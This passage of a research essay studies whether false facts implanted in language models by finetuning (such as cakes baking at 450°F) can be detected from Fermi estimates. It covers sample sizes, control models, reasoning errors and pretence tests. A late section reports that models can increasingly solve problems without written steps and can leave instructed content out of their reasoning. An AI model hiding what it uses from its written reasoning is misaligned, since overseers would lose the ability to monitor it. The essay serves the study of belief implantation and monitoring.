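The researchers also tried putting up to 200 of the training examples in the prompt of an unmodified GPT-3.5, which essentially failed. So the models had probably worked out the location during training, not when they read the question. Learning each place took about 5,000 examples, all on one narrow task, and the ability was unreliable elsewhere. Models that had learned arithmetic functions from input-output examples could often write out the function, but when they had to apply one function to the result of another,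 they beat the baseline by only 6%.

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) extends this line of work by studying whether a model can use facts from earlier training to explain examples from later training. It also cites Betley and colleagues, who found that models could describe behaviour they had learned from examples alone.

These results suggest that a direct question can test more than whether a model can repeat a claim, since a model that answers "Paris" here has no such claim to repeat. Researchers could apply the same approach to the cake example by training a model on oven lifetimes and energy bills that only make sense at 450°F, then asking about the temperature. An answer of 450°F would show that the model had linked the temperature to its consequences, though only in the direction from consequences to temperature.

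### What written reasoning changes for estimates

Most published estimation probes let the model write out its reasoning. Once a model has written that the bakery's ovens run at 450°F, later steps can use that temperature like any other fact in the prompt. Success therefore shows that the model can recall the fact and use it in written steps, but not that it can combine the fact with the rest of what it has learned without writing the steps out. A model that can't do this, a failure known as the two-hop curse, could still produce a consistent budget.

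Even when the model reasons in writing, it has to work out which links to follow in the bakery question, whereas a multi-hop question's wording indicates them, for example by mentioning the country where someone holds citizenship. An estimate is therefore a harder test of whether the model recognises that a fact is relevant, though an easier test of whether it can join facts.

The results also matter for ambiguous responses, some of which may rely on the false temperature without stating it. This seems fairly uncommon after ordinary finetuning, so the judge may be missing few such cases. But Shi finetuned each model on seven sentences per fact, while Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents. Training on that much text, with the fact's consequences spelled out in many ways, could let the fact affect an estimate without appearing in it.

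## Can the final number alone reveal the belief?

If a false belief changes a model's estimate without appearing in the text, the only trace of it is in the final number. Researchers can rarely detect the belief from a single number, because estimates vary too much for other reasons. But they could detect it by collecting many estimates and comparing them with those of a model that doesn't hold the belief.

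### An estimate as a sum of logarithms

Most Fermi estimates multiply a few factors. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the effect of changing one factor is easier to see.

log₁₀(estimate) = log₁₀(factor 1) + log₁₀(factor 2) + log₁₀(factor 3) + …

On this scale, one unit is a factor of ten. A false fact that multiplies one factor by *r* adds δ = log₁₀ *r* to the total and leaves the other terms alone. But a model picks its words partly at random, so the other terms vary from answer to answer, and the total varies with a standard deviation of σ. A researcher who sees only the final number has to distinguish a shift of δ from this random variation.

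The total can't identify the factors, because different factors can produce the same total. In the tuition example from Slocum and colleagues, the prompted and edited models reached nearly the same total in different ways.

| Logarithm of | Prompted model | Edited model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmes (23 and 17) | 1.36 | 1.23 | −0.13 |
| Students per programme (20 and 25) | 1.30 | 1.40 | +0.10 |
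| Tuition ($50,000 and $55,000) | 4.70 | 4.74 | +0.04 |
| Total | 7.36 | 7.37 | +0.01 |

The prompted model assumed about a third more programmes, but the other two factors cancelled this out.

A model can get a close estimate from factors that make no sense. Kalyan and colleagues had a model estimate how many people are in the air over Europe at any moment. It multiplied 10,000 airborne people by "around 10 stations in Europe" and got 100,000. The reference answer was 85,090, so the estimate scored 0.98 out of 1.

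### How many estimates does the cake claim need?

Suppose a researcher asks how much a bakery spends on oven energy each year, and that an oven's energy use is proportional to how far it heats above a 70°F room. Using the false temperature instead of the true one then multiplies the estimated energy use by (false temperature − 70) / (true temperature − 70), with both temperatures in °F.

(450 − 70) ÷ (350 − 70) = 380 ÷ 280 ≈ 1.36

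δ = log₁₀ 1.36 ≈ 0.13

Suppose also that σ is 0.5, so a typical answer differs from the model's own average by a factor of about three. The standard formula for comparing two averages gives *n*, the number of estimates the researcher needs from each of two models, one with the false fact and one without.

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² σ² ÷ δ² = 2 × 7.84 × 0.25 ÷ 0.0176 ≈ 223

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, counting shifts in either direction, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real shift.

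Asking each model 223 times is feasible, but the number rises quickly as δ shrinks. If the question is about a wider budget, of which energy is only 30%, the budget rises by a factor of 1 + 0.3 × 0.36, or about 1.11. That makes δ about 0.044, a third of its previous size. Because *n* is inversely proportional to the square of δ, it increases ninefold, to about 2,000.

A fact with a large effect is much easier to detect. If a model believed that each student uses 180 litres of water a day instead of 18, its estimate of a school's weekly water use would be ten times as high. With δ = 1, the formula gives a sample size of only four estimates per model.

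These figures depend on several assumptions.

- The changed factor multiplies the others, or makes up a known share of the total.
- The model uses the false fact every time and otherwise estimates in the same way.
- The answers are independent and, on the logarithmic scale, roughly follow a bell curve with the same scatter in both models.
- The researcher has predicted δ correctly.

The last assumption is doubtful even for ovens. A cake might need less time at 450°F, which would reduce the extra energy and could even reverse the shift. If the estimates then fell, the researcher would have trouble telling which version of the fact they supported.

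### How much do models' estimates vary?

Early models were so inaccurate that their final estimates revealed little. In 2021, the models that Kalyan and colleagues trained were off by about two orders of magnitude on average. Their scoring deducts a third of the marks for each order of magnitude of error, so an estimate off by three orders or more scores zero. The best direct answers from their main language model averaged 0.21 on real questions, while answering 1,000 to every question scored 0.22.

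Later models did better but still made large errors. In *LLM for Complex Reasoning Task*, Liu, Rabat Villarreal and colleagues (2025) gave the same kind of questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B. The models scored between 0.40 and 0.50, which means their average error was at least 1.5 orders of magnitude.

Clear wording seems to help. With the most detailed prompts, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50 on clear, concise questions and 0.35 on the rest. The study reports the same pattern for the other two models, but their scores on the less clear questions nearly match their overall scores, which can't be right if those models did better on the clear ones.

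Asking a model how sure it is may not give an accurate σ. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) asked small commercial models for ranges that should contain the true answer with a given probability. The 99% ranges contained it only about 65% of the time. Asking for more confidence hardly changed the result. GPT-4o-mini's 90% ranges contained the answer 63% of the time, and its 99% ranges contained it 64% of the time.

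Epstein and colleagues corrected this with questions whose answers they knew. They measured how far outside each range the true answer fell, then widened the model's other ranges enough to cover the intended share of true answers. This worked, but even a corrected range isn't the σ in the formula, because it describes how far an answer may be from the truth, while σ describes how far repeated answers are from each other.

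Keeping only the estimates a model is confident about wouldn't help much either. In *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025), models including the reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini gave probability distributions for 178 statistics, such as the average weight of American adults with certain medical conditions. The distributions were about as informative as five real data points, and a model's confidence was only weakly related to its accuracy.

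The best evidence on σ comes from Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*. They asked 15 open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, 529 of the questions that Kalyan and colleagues had gathered, and collected 2.51 million answers. Most models answered each question about 350 times. Within groups of five answers to the same question, the median model had a standard deviation of about 0.8 orders of magnitude. For Llama 3.3 70B, the model that Slocum and colleagues used, it was only 0.33.

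Scatter also depends on temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. Qwen3-8B, the model Sutradhar and Roger started from, had a σ of about 0.52 at a temperature of 0.4 and 0.73 at 1, the temperature they used. A σ of 0.5 is therefore a reasonable middle value, but the number of estimates needed changes a lot when σ is higher or lower.

| Effect of the false fact | δ | σ = 0.33 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 |
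|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery budget, 30% of it energy | 0.044 | about 870 | about 2,000 | about 5,100 |
| Bakery's oven energy | 0.13 | 98 | 223 | 571 |
| Length of Jupiter's year, if gravity followed an inverse cube law | 0.36 | 14 | 31 | 79 |
| Any total that becomes ten times as large | 1 | 2 | 4 | 11 |

The smallest numbers in the table are too optimistic, because a researcher can't measure σ well from two or four answers.

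Real estimates also don't fit a bell curve well. On at least half of the questions, three or more of Llama's five answers were exactly the same number. Across all the models, a few answers were wildly wrong, one by 142 orders of magnitude. Fortuna and Bertalanič limited the influence of these outliers by counting any error above five orders of magnitude as five. Identical answers are harder to deal with. If a model always rounds a bakery's energy bill to $10,000, a modest change in temperature may not affect the answer, however many times the researcher asks.

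Fortuna and Bertalanič didn't test the strongest commercial models, and they turned off extended reasoning in the models they did test. Models that reason longer could be more consistent, so a researcher should measure σ for the model in question rather than take it from this study.

### Errors that repetition can't remove

Repeating a question shows what a model tends to answer, but that answer may be wrong. Fortuna and Bertalanič measure each answer's error in orders of magnitude and split it into three parts.

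error = overall bias + error shared by all the model's answers to this question + random remainder

If the researcher averages *N* answers, the random parts partly cancel. The expected squared error across questions is then as follows.

(overall bias)² + variance of the shared errors + (variance of the random remainders ÷ N)

Only the last term shrinks as *N* grows, and it was small because shared errors accounted for 90.6% of the variance in the median model. Averaging thirty answers reduced the typical error by only 1.7%. If the models had been right on average for each question, the error would have fallen by 74% to 79%.

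For Llama 3.3 70B, the shared errors had a standard deviation of 2.64 orders of magnitude, about 20 times the shift expected from the oven temperature. If a researcher asked this model for a bakery's energy bill thirty times, the average would estimate the model's usual answer to within about 15%. But if that answer were too high, the researcher couldn't tell whether the model had the wrong oven temperature or overestimated what bakeries spend.

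Having several copies of a model discuss the question doesn't solve this. After two rounds in which each copy saw the others' answers and could revise its own, the typical spread within groups of five fell by 93%, but the shared errors stayed about the same.

Other models don't provide a neutral standard either, because they tend to be wrong in the same direction on the same questions. All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, and the median model switched from one to the other at about two million. Even after Fortuna and Bertalanič removed this trend, different models' errors on the same questions correlated at 0.60 to 0.69.

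The trend might also make false facts harder to detect. When the true answer was ten times as large, Llama's estimate was typically about 4.6 times as large. If its estimates responded to a changed factor in the same way, the oven shift would fall from 0.13 to 0.09, and the researcher would need about 500 estimates per model instead of 223. But the study found this pattern across different questions and didn't test whether it holds when one fact changes.

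### Comparisons that cancel the shared error

The simplest remedy is to ask the model the same questions before and after implanting the fact. An error that the model makes both times cancels out when the researcher subtracts the logarithms of one set of estimates from those of the other.

after − before = δ + any other effect of the training + random scatter

A model that always overestimates a bakery's costs by a factor of ten can therefore still show a shift of 0.13. The comparison doesn't require the true answer, which nobody knows for most Fermi questions.

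The remaining problem is that training has other effects that could change an estimate. It can make the implanted topic more salient. After Slocum and colleagues taught a model a false account of how Relyvrio, a drug for ALS, won approval, the model mentioned the drug when asked for advice on a career in health policy. Sutradhar and Roger also warn that finetuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to the implanted fact.

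A control model helps separate these effects from the effect of the false fact. Researchers could train a copy of the original model on the same number of documents about an unrelated false fact, such as one about a golfer's career. This would show the general effects of the training, but not the effects of thousands of documents about bakeries. A copy trained on similar documents in which cakes bake at 350°F would be a better control for those. Sutradhar and Roger store a matching true fact for each of their false ones, so researchers could generate both sets of documents in the same way.

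Suppose, with invented figures, that the three models give these average estimates of a bakery's yearly energy bill.

| Model | Average estimate | Ratio to the unmodified model |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | $10,000 | 1.00 |
| Trained on 350°F | $11,500 | 1.15 |
| Trained on 450°F | $15,600 | 1.56 |

Comparing the two trained models is a fairer way to measure the false fact's effect than comparing estimates before and after training. Training on the false temperature raised the estimate by 56%, but training on the true temperature also raised it by 15%, presumably because the documents mention large bakeries. Dividing the false-temperature model's estimate by the true-temperature model's, $15,600 ÷ $11,500, gives 1.36, the ratio expected from the false temperature.

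It's also better to ask many questions than to ask one question hundreds of times. The two sets of documents will never match perfectly, and a stray sentence about the price of electricity could change every answer to the energy question. Repeating the question would only measure that change more precisely. Across many questions, such accidental changes should partly cancel out. Fortuna and Bertalanič treat the question as their unit of analysis for a similar reason, even though they have hundreds of answers to each.

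Existing question sets are too small to reveal a belief reliably from the final numbers alone. If each model answers each of Sutradhar and Roger's eight questions about a fact once, and σ is 0.5, the numbers would reliably reveal only shifts of at least about 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five.

Researchers can reduce the number of estimates they need by choosing questions with a large δ. The easiest way is to ask about something closely related to the fact being tested. Ottawa is about 70 metres above sea level and Kathmandu about 1,400, so a model that placed Canada's capital in the Himalayas might give an estimate of its altitude 20 times as high, but asking for the altitude is almost the same as asking where the capital is.

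The belief is easier to detect with a quantity that depends on the square or cube of the changed factor. Suppose a model has learned that the Earth is twice as wide as it really is. Its estimate of how long it would take to drive around the equator should double, and detecting that takes 44 estimates per model if σ is 0.5. Its estimate of how many Moons would fit inside the Earth should be eight times as high, and detecting that takes only five. The Moon question doesn't mention the Earth's width, and the model still has to work out the volume itself.

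### Turning a number into evidence

A likelihood ratio measures how much better one version of the fact predicts the result than the other does. This is more useful than a significance test, which shows whether two averages differ. Suppose tests on a control model show that estimates average *m* on the logarithmic scale when a model uses the true fact. An estimate with logarithm *x* then has the following likelihood ratio:

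likelihood ratio = exp[δ(x − m − δ/2) ÷ σ²]

A value above 1 favours the false version, and a value below 1 favours the true one. The two versions predict *x* equally well when it lies halfway between their averages.

If the control model's energy estimates average $10,000, a model that believes the false temperature should average about $13,600. Suppose the tested model answers exactly $13,600. With σ at 0.5, the likelihood ratio is only 1.04, so the answer is almost no evidence that the model believes the false temperature. For a false fact that makes the total ten times as large, an answer that matches the prediction would have a ratio of about 7.

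Evidence builds up over many estimates. If researchers collect *n* estimates from each of two models and the average logarithms of those estimates differ by *d*, the likelihood ratio depends on both *n* and *d*.

likelihood ratio = exp[nδ(d − δ/2) ÷ 2σ²]

With 223 estimates from each model and a difference of exactly 0.13, the ratio is about 50. If the averages don't differ, the ratio is about 1/50, which is equally strong evidence for the true version. A researcher who initially put the chance that the model used the false fact at 10% should raise it to about 85% after seeing a ratio of 50.

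The text of a response can be far more informative than its final total. Suppose a model with the false fact writes 450°F as the normal cake temperature in 40% of its estimates, and a control model does so in 1%. A single response containing that figure then has a likelihood ratio of 40, which is nearly as much evidence as 446 totals provide without the text. The totals are therefore useful mainly when the text doesn't show which version of the fact the model used.

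A likelihood ratio can also mislead, because it compares only the versions that the researcher thought of. Suppose the false-fact model's energy estimates are about three times as high as the control's, so that *d* is 0.5. The likelihood ratio is then more than 100 billion to one in favour of the false version. But believing the false temperature would raise the estimates by only 36%, so neither version explains the result. The model may instead have learned that bakeries are expensive to run.

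Researchers can guard against this by predicting a pattern of shifts instead of a single one. The false temperature should raise the estimate of oven energy by 0.13, raise the estimate of the wider budget by 0.044 and leave the rent estimate unchanged. A model that had only learned to expect large sums would probably raise all three by similar amounts. Researchers can include this as a third possibility and calculate how well it predicts the results.

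## How can a reasoning error be told from a different belief?

An odd estimate may come from a false belief, but it can also come from misjudging another factor, breaking the question down badly, mixing up units or making an arithmetic mistake. Researchers can separate these causes by changing or fixing one part of the estimate at a time. The model's written reasoning also helps, though it shows how a total follows from the model's assumptions better than it shows where those assumptions came from.

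### What else an estimate tests

A single estimate tests the fact together with everything else the model combined with it. The examples below about jelly beans, cigarettes and a city's population are real outputs published by Kalyan and colleagues in 2021, and the two about tuition come from Slocum and colleagues' finetuned model. The bakery examples are invented.

| Where the problem lies | Example |
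|---|---|
| The fact itself | The model budgets for ovens at 450°F because it takes that to be normal for cakes |
| Another factor | To work out how many jelly beans fill a bucket, it gives the bucket a volume of 0.005 cubic feet, or about 140 ml |
| The link from fact to quantity | It assumes 450°F but thinks commercial ovens can run that hot without extra wear |
| The breakdown | To count every cigarette ever smoked, it asks itself twice how many cigarettes people smoke in the US each year and multiplies the two answers |
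| The units | It gives a city's population in square seconds |
| The arithmetic | It multiplies 952 by $64,350 and gets a total $20,000 too high |
| The reading of the question | It counts research income as tuition revenue |
| Leaving the fact out | It says 450°F when asked, but sets maintenance at 3% of revenue and never considers temperature |

Some of these errors are far larger than the effect researchers are looking for. In the earlier bakery example, the false temperature raised the yearly budget by a factor of 1.25, from $4,000 to $5,000. A model that works out a monthly budget and reports it as a yearly one is off by a factor of 12.

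An error in another factor may also reflect a belief, though not the one under test. The jelly bean system divided a bucket volume of 0.005 cubic feet by a bean volume of 0.0005 and answered 10, while the reference answer was 5,583. It would have answered 1,340 with the reference volume for the bucket (0.67 cubic feet), but only 42 with the reference volume for the bean, so most of the error comes from the bucket. The estimate doesn't show whether the system "believed" that buckets are that small or just produced a number to complete the sentence.

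Two models can also agree on the facts but interpret the question differently. Liu and colleagues give the example of how many golf balls you would have to put into the world's oceans to flood all the land. Sources define "the world's oceans" in different ways, so solvers with the same beliefs about geography could start from different volumes of water.

Leaving the fact out is the hardest problem to spot because the estimate can look normal. A model that believes the false temperature but budgets from a general figure for oven life will give much the same answer as an unmodified model. A model that considers the temperature and decides it doesn't affect wear will too.

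### Checking the tuition calculation

The finetuned model's estimate of $66 million in tuition revenue shows how much these problems can differ in size. With the arithmetic done correctly, its calculation is as follows.

14 programmes × 68 students = 952 students

952 × $64,350 = $61,261,200

$61,261,200 × 0.87 = $53,297,244

$53,297,244 + $12,700,000 = $65,997,244

The published transcript has $61,281,200 before the reduction for dropouts and $53,304,564 after it. The second figure isn't 87% of the first, nor of the correct product. The model may have made two arithmetic errors, or someone may have miscopied a digit when preparing the transcript. The final answer is only $7,320 too high, or about 0.01%. By comparison, the prompted model rounded 22.5 programmes up to 23, which added $500,000 to its total and wouldn't count as a mistake in a Fermi estimate.

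The choices behind the calculation matter much more. Comparing them with those of the mechanistically edited model, which didn't mention the Fibonacci claim, shows why the two estimates differ by a factor of nearly three.

| | Finetuned | Edited | Effect on the finetuned total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmes | 14 | 17 | × 0.82 |
| Students per programme | 68 | 25 | × 2.72 |
| Tuition per student | $64,350 | $55,000 | × 1.17 |
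| Reduction for dropouts | 13% | None | × 0.87 |
| Research income | $12.7 million | None | × 1.24 |
| Arithmetic slips | $7,320 | None | × 1.0001 |
| Total | $66.0 million | $23.4 million | × 2.82 |

Enrolment accounts for nearly all of the gap. If the finetuned model had assumed 25 students per programme and counted only tuition, it would have reached 14 × 25 × $64,350, or $22.5 million, which is close to the other two models' estimates.

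Several other choices in the response are doubtful. The reduction for dropouts makes little sense if 68 is the average number enrolled, because students who drop out still pay tuition until they leave. The list of northeastern programmes includes two at Stanford, which is in California. If the total of 14 programmes includes those two, removing them would cut it by a seventh. The response also says that programmes last two years, so the tuition would roughly double if 68 were the yearly intake and not the total enrolment.

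None of this shows why the finetuned model chose 68. The figure could reflect the implanted claim, but the model gave no reason for it, and the prompted model mentioned the same claim and assumed 20. The finetuned model may also have learned to describe everything in this field as large and successful, or it may have happened to produce a high number in this one response.

### Changing one part at a time

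The easiest control is to recompute the arithmetic with a script. If the total is still strange, the cause is something other than the arithmetic. The script can also check the units if the model writes them down. For example, multiplying programmes by students per programme and by dollars per student should give an answer in dollars.

Researchers can also ask for each factor separately, for example how many students a specialist master's programme in finance usually enrols. If a model gives 25 when asked directly but uses 68 in the estimate, it has no stable view of enrolment. If it gives 68 both times, it has a stable view that raises the estimate, though researchers still need to check whether the implanted fact influenced that view. A model that gives a sensible value for every factor but a strange total has made an error in choosing or combining them. This control is less useful for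 the implanted fact itself, since asking for the cake temperature is a direct question.

A stricter control supplies every factor except the one at issue. For the bakery, the question might specify that a shop bakes only cakes, has four ovens at $15,000 each, and runs them at the normal temperature for cakes, and that an oven lasts 15 years at 350°F and 12 years at 450°F. The model then has to supply only the temperature, and a yearly budget of $4,000 or $5,000 shows which one it used. Neither the way it breaks down the problem nor its estimates of other factors can cause the difference. But the question is now much less indirect, because it names both temperatures and makes it obvious that they matter.

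Stating the fact keeps more of the original question. Researchers tell the model that cakes bake at 350°F in one run, tell it 450°F in another, and say nothing about temperature in a third. The figures below are invented, and each is an average of enough answers to reduce random variation.

| Told 350°F | Told 450°F | Told nothing | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 | The model was already using 450°F |
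| $4,000 | $5,000 | $4,000 | It was using 350°F, or an ordinary oven life without thinking about temperature |
| $4,500 | $4,500 | $4,500 | Temperature plays no part in its estimate |
| $8,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | It was using 450°F and also overestimates something else |

In the third case, the question can't show what the model takes to be true of cakes, so the researcher needs a better one. In the second case, if the model says 450°F when asked directly, researchers could ask it to list the conditions that affect oven wear before it estimates anything. If it lists 450°F, it had the false fact available but failed to use it. If it lists 350°F, the true fact is the one it has available for this kind of task.

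If a model's estimate shifts after it is told the fact, that doesn't prove it believes the fact, because models tend to go along with information they are given. When Slocum and colleagues had a simulated web search return the false description, the search result strongly affected even the unmodified model's answers. The useful evidence is which of the two runs resembles the estimate the model gave without being told.

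The remaining control is a matched question that needs the same kind of calculation but doesn't depend on the fact. For oven maintenance, researchers could ask how much the bakery should set aside to replace its delivery vans, which also requires multiplying a number of machines by a price and dividing by a lifetime. A model that inflates both budgets has probably learned to overestimate costs or underestimate how long equipment lasts. For the tuition question, they could ask about enrolment in master's degrees in architecture or public health. If the finetuned model assumes unusually large classes there too, the figure of 68 has little to do with Fibonacci ratios.

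Another control is to ask the model to check its work, but an answer that survives checking could be either a belief or a mistake the model keeps making. Slocum and colleagues found that beliefs survive. They implanted six false facts in Qwen3-32B and told it to think critically for up to 30 steps before answering direct questions. This made almost no difference, and the model changed sides partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. Many errors survive too. When Fortuna and Bertalanič had models revise their own estimates, the improvement was about as small as with debate, which cut the error by about 2%.

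A repeated mistake does not point to a particular cause either. Fortuna and Bertalanič note that similar training text, question wording, and errors in the answer key could all make models err in the same direction. They audited the key and flagged 5.5% of the answers as possibly wrong, but removing those questions changed the models' shared errors only slightly. Changing the prompt had a larger effect. Among models run with both the original and revised prompts, the revised one reduced the average error by 0.20 orders of magnitude, whereas the false temperature in the bakery example shifts the maintenance budget by only about 0.10.

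### What happens when someone supplies the facts

When Kalyan and colleagues introduced Fermi problems to AI research, they used a version of the control in which the model is given the factors. They trained T5, a language model from Google, to answer each question directly and also to write a solution as a small program, which a computer ran so that arithmetic slips would not affect that solution's score. Depending on the version of the task, they gave the model only the facts it needed, 20 facts including some irrelevant ones, or no facts.

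| Facts supplied | Programs that ran | Match with the needed facts | Score of computed answer | Score of direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the needed ones | 76% | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 20, some irrelevant | 85% | 0.82 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| None | 76% | Not measured | 0.04 | 0.21 |

All scores run from 0 to 1. When the model was given only the facts it needed, it used almost exactly the right ones and its programs did the arithmetic, but its answers still averaged only 0.36. About a quarter of the programs didn't run and scored zero. The rest averaged 0.47 (0.36 ÷ 0.76), so the model must often have combined the right facts in the wrong way.

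Adding irrelevant facts from similar questions made the model worse at picking the facts it needed, and its score fell to 0.23. Adding random facts did no harm. Choosing the relevant facts was therefore a separate difficulty from knowing them. A finetuned model needs the same ability to choose when a question about a bakery contains no hint about temperature.

Not knowing the facts accounts for only part of the fall from 0.36 to 0.04 when the model had to supply its own, because a list of the needed facts also gives away much of the solution. Someone who reads the three figures in the school water example can guess that they should multiply them. Without the list, the model had to find the values and also work out how to break down the problem.

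In 2022, Ofir Press and colleagues named a related measure the "compositionality gap", which is the share of questions a model gets wrong even though it can answer every part correctly. The gap was around 40% for the GPT-3 models, and larger models did no better. It persists when models must answer without written steps. This year, the models in *ImplicitHop* failed between 36% and 63% of two-link questions.

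Researchers could measure the same gap for estimates. They would take the questions for which a model gives a reasonable value for every factor when asked about each one separately, then count how often its full estimate is still unreasonable. A model with a large gap is a poor subject for an estimation probe, because its failure to use an implanted fact is weak evidence that it doesn't hold the fact.

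### Does written reasoning show what produced the number?

Systems in 2021 could give a good answer alongside a bad explanation. On Kalyan and colleagues' simpler, template-based questions with no facts supplied, T5's direct answers scored 0.84, but its written solutions scored only 0.18. The calculations in those solutions therefore did not produce the direct answers.

Newer models usually write their reasoning before the total, so the total is more likely to depend on that reasoning. Apart from the tiny slips, the finetuned model's $66 million follows from its stated figures. But the reasoning begins with 14 programmes and 68 students already chosen, and an implanted fact would have to affect the choice of those figures.

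The order of the text gives a partial clue, because a language model writes from beginning to end and a sentence can influence only what comes after it. The finetuned model wrote about brain scans, the hedge fund and Fibonacci ratios before it gave any figures, although the question asked about market demand last. These sentences could have raised its enrolment figure. The edited model discussed demand only after it had finished the calculation, so that discussion can't have affected its total. It may only explain a number the model had reached in some other way.

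A more direct test is to edit the reasoning and let the model continue from there. Researchers could stop the bakery response just after the model writes 450°F, change this to 350°F, and see whether the budget falls. If it doesn't, the temperature probably didn't affect the budget. For the tuition estimate, they could delete the passage on Fibonacci ratios and have the model choose its figures again. However, this tests only the influence of the visible text. A model might still choose 68 because of something it learned in training and never wrote down.

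Sometimes the reasoning shows a model weighing both versions of a fact. In one of Slocum and colleagues' transcripts, Qwen3-32B acknowledges that 350°F is common advice for cakes and then decides on 450°F anyway. It's hard to read this as a reasoning error. A response that mentions only one temperature is less informative, because the reader can't tell whether the model considered the other.

Reading a model's reasoning could become less useful as models learn to do more without it. In December, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, reported that several of the properties that let people follow what models are doing are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). In the technical paper behind that report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than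 they expected.

In one test, AISI gave models maths problems to solve without writing any steps. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about the results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The earlier models could solve only problems that would take the student about 6 minutes. A Fermi estimate with three or four factors involves much less calculation than these problems, although the model also has to recall the facts, which a maths problem usually provides.

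AISI also told models to leave particular content out of their written reasoning. Recent models could do this better than earlier ones, but had trouble keeping it up over tens of thousands of words, which is far more than an estimate takes. The models were following an explicit instruction, and AISI has no figures on how often they leave things out in ordinary use, so this is evidence only that they can. Still, a model that can solve a problem without writing about some part of it could use 450°F in a budget that never mentions temperature.

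OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines what produces both abilities. Models reason better without written steps when initial training has made them better at predicting text, and some architectural changes also help. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can make them better at controlling what their reasoning contains. OpenAI calls the two abilities imperfect indicators of how easy a model is to monitor, but expects monitoring through written reasoning to become harder as models become more intelligent.

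draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the link with text prediction. The post also mentions reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a design that passes text through the same layers repeatedly. This could help with the two-hop curse, because a looped model that finds the first fact in a late layer could look up the second on the next pass.

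To check whether a model uses a fact without writing it down, researchers can ask for the number alone and compare it with the number the same model gives after written reasoning. If the false temperature shifts both numbers by a similar amount, the model doesn't need to write the temperature down to use it.

### What changes as models improve

Arithmetic slips should matter less over time. A model that can solve a 40-minute competition problem without writing out its reasoning is unlikely to get 952 × $64,350 wrong, and a program can catch the mistake if it does. Mixed-up units and meaningless breakdowns, like the ones T5 produced in 2021, should also become rarer.

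Better calculation doesn't supply facts such as how many students a graduate programme enrols, though. Most of the error in the small models that Fortuna and Bertalanič tested was the same every time, whereas careless slips should vary from one answer to the next. So even these models seem to have been limited mainly by something other than careless slips. A single answer was within about a factor of three of the truth on only 12% to 34% of questions, depending on the model.

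When a model makes fewer reasoning errors, an odd estimate is more likely to reflect an odd assumption. But the researcher still has to work out which assumption it was, and whether it came from the implanted fact. Stronger models may make this harder, because they may more often reach an estimate without using the implanted fact. Kalyan and colleagues point out that a good solver splits a problem into parts that it can estimate well. For example, a model that can estimate a bakery's typical maintenance spending directly doesn't need to work out how quickly its ovens wear out.

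## Could the model be going along with a claim it does not hold?

A model can use an implanted fact in an estimate without taking it to be true, much as an actor can work out what a character would spend in a year. Models given false facts in a prompt seem to do this. In tests by Slocum and colleagues, they used the facts in Fermi estimates about as readily as finetuned models did, but often gave them up when told to reconsider. A single estimate can't show whether a model takes a fact to be true, so researchers have also put models under pressure and examined their internal states.

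### What survives a challenge

In one test, Slocum and colleagues used a system prompt to tell each model that it had just learned something false in training and should answer from "common sense and first principles". They then asked open-ended direct questions about the implanted fact. The share of answers consistent with that fact fell only slightly for finetuned models but substantially for prompted ones.

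Their transcripts about the 2022 abortion vote in Kansas show how the finetuned and prompted models differ. Voters rejected the amendment, but in the false version it passed by 52% to 48%. After the warning, the finetuned model still gave the false result and margin, while the prompted model gave the true result. The prompted model also replaced the amendment's invented name, "Value the Unborn", with its real one, "Value Them Both", so it had the true account available all along.

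The test is a little unfair to prompted models. A prompted model's context presumably contains two messages, one promoting the false claim and one inviting doubt, and the model may be following the second. A finetuned model gets only the message inviting doubt. The prompted model's reversal is good evidence that it never held the claim, but the finetuned model's continued agreement with the claim is weaker evidence that it did.

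The researchers also showed the models a passage that agreed with the false fact, told them that another model with some false beliefs had written it, and asked what was wrong with it. The prompted model answered that the amendment had failed, with 59% voting against. The finetuned model objected only to a minor point about a six-week abortion ban and did not correct the false result. Finetuned models usually missed the falsehood, except with the least plausible facts.

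In the test that sounds hardest, Claude 4 Sonnet argued for four turns that the implanted fact led to contradictions. Finetuned models mostly kept defending the fact and sometimes tried to persuade Claude of it, while prompted models often conceded. But the published Kansas debate is not very demanding. Against the finetuned model, Claude mainly argues that a four-point win is too narrow to change the law immediately, which isn't a contradiction, and it never mentions that voters rejected the amendment. The prompted model ends its debate by apologising and calling its story "problematic", but it doesn't say that the amendment failed either.

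Refusing to change one's mind is also an odd standard for belief. When a simulated web search returned the true description, finetuned models abandoned the false version much more often. Someone who sincerely believed that the amendment had passed would also change their mind after reading the official result.

Finetuning might also make a model more willing to accept claims in general, which may explain some of its firmness about the false fact it was taught. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether 24 invented things, such as the Ondari River, were real or fictional. The original Qwen3-8B gave "real" an average probability of 0.8%. Models that had each learned one false fact by finetuning gave it 34%, although they still recognised most well-known fiction, such as Hogwarts.

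### Models told to pretend

Slocum and colleagues told an unmodified model to pretend that the false description was true, to see how a role-playing model would score on these tests. It scored well on open-ended and multiple-choice questions, so a high score on those can't rule out pretence. It did badly when they also told it to scrutinise its own reasoning.

They then used scenarios in which a wrong answer would cause real harm. Developers train chat models to avoid harm, so a model that is only going along with a false claim should be more likely to correct it in these scenarios. In an invented example, a patient with ALS plans to give up another treatment because of the false claim that Relyvrio cut the disease's progress by 37%. The model should correct the patient if it is only going along with the claim, but not if it holds the claim.

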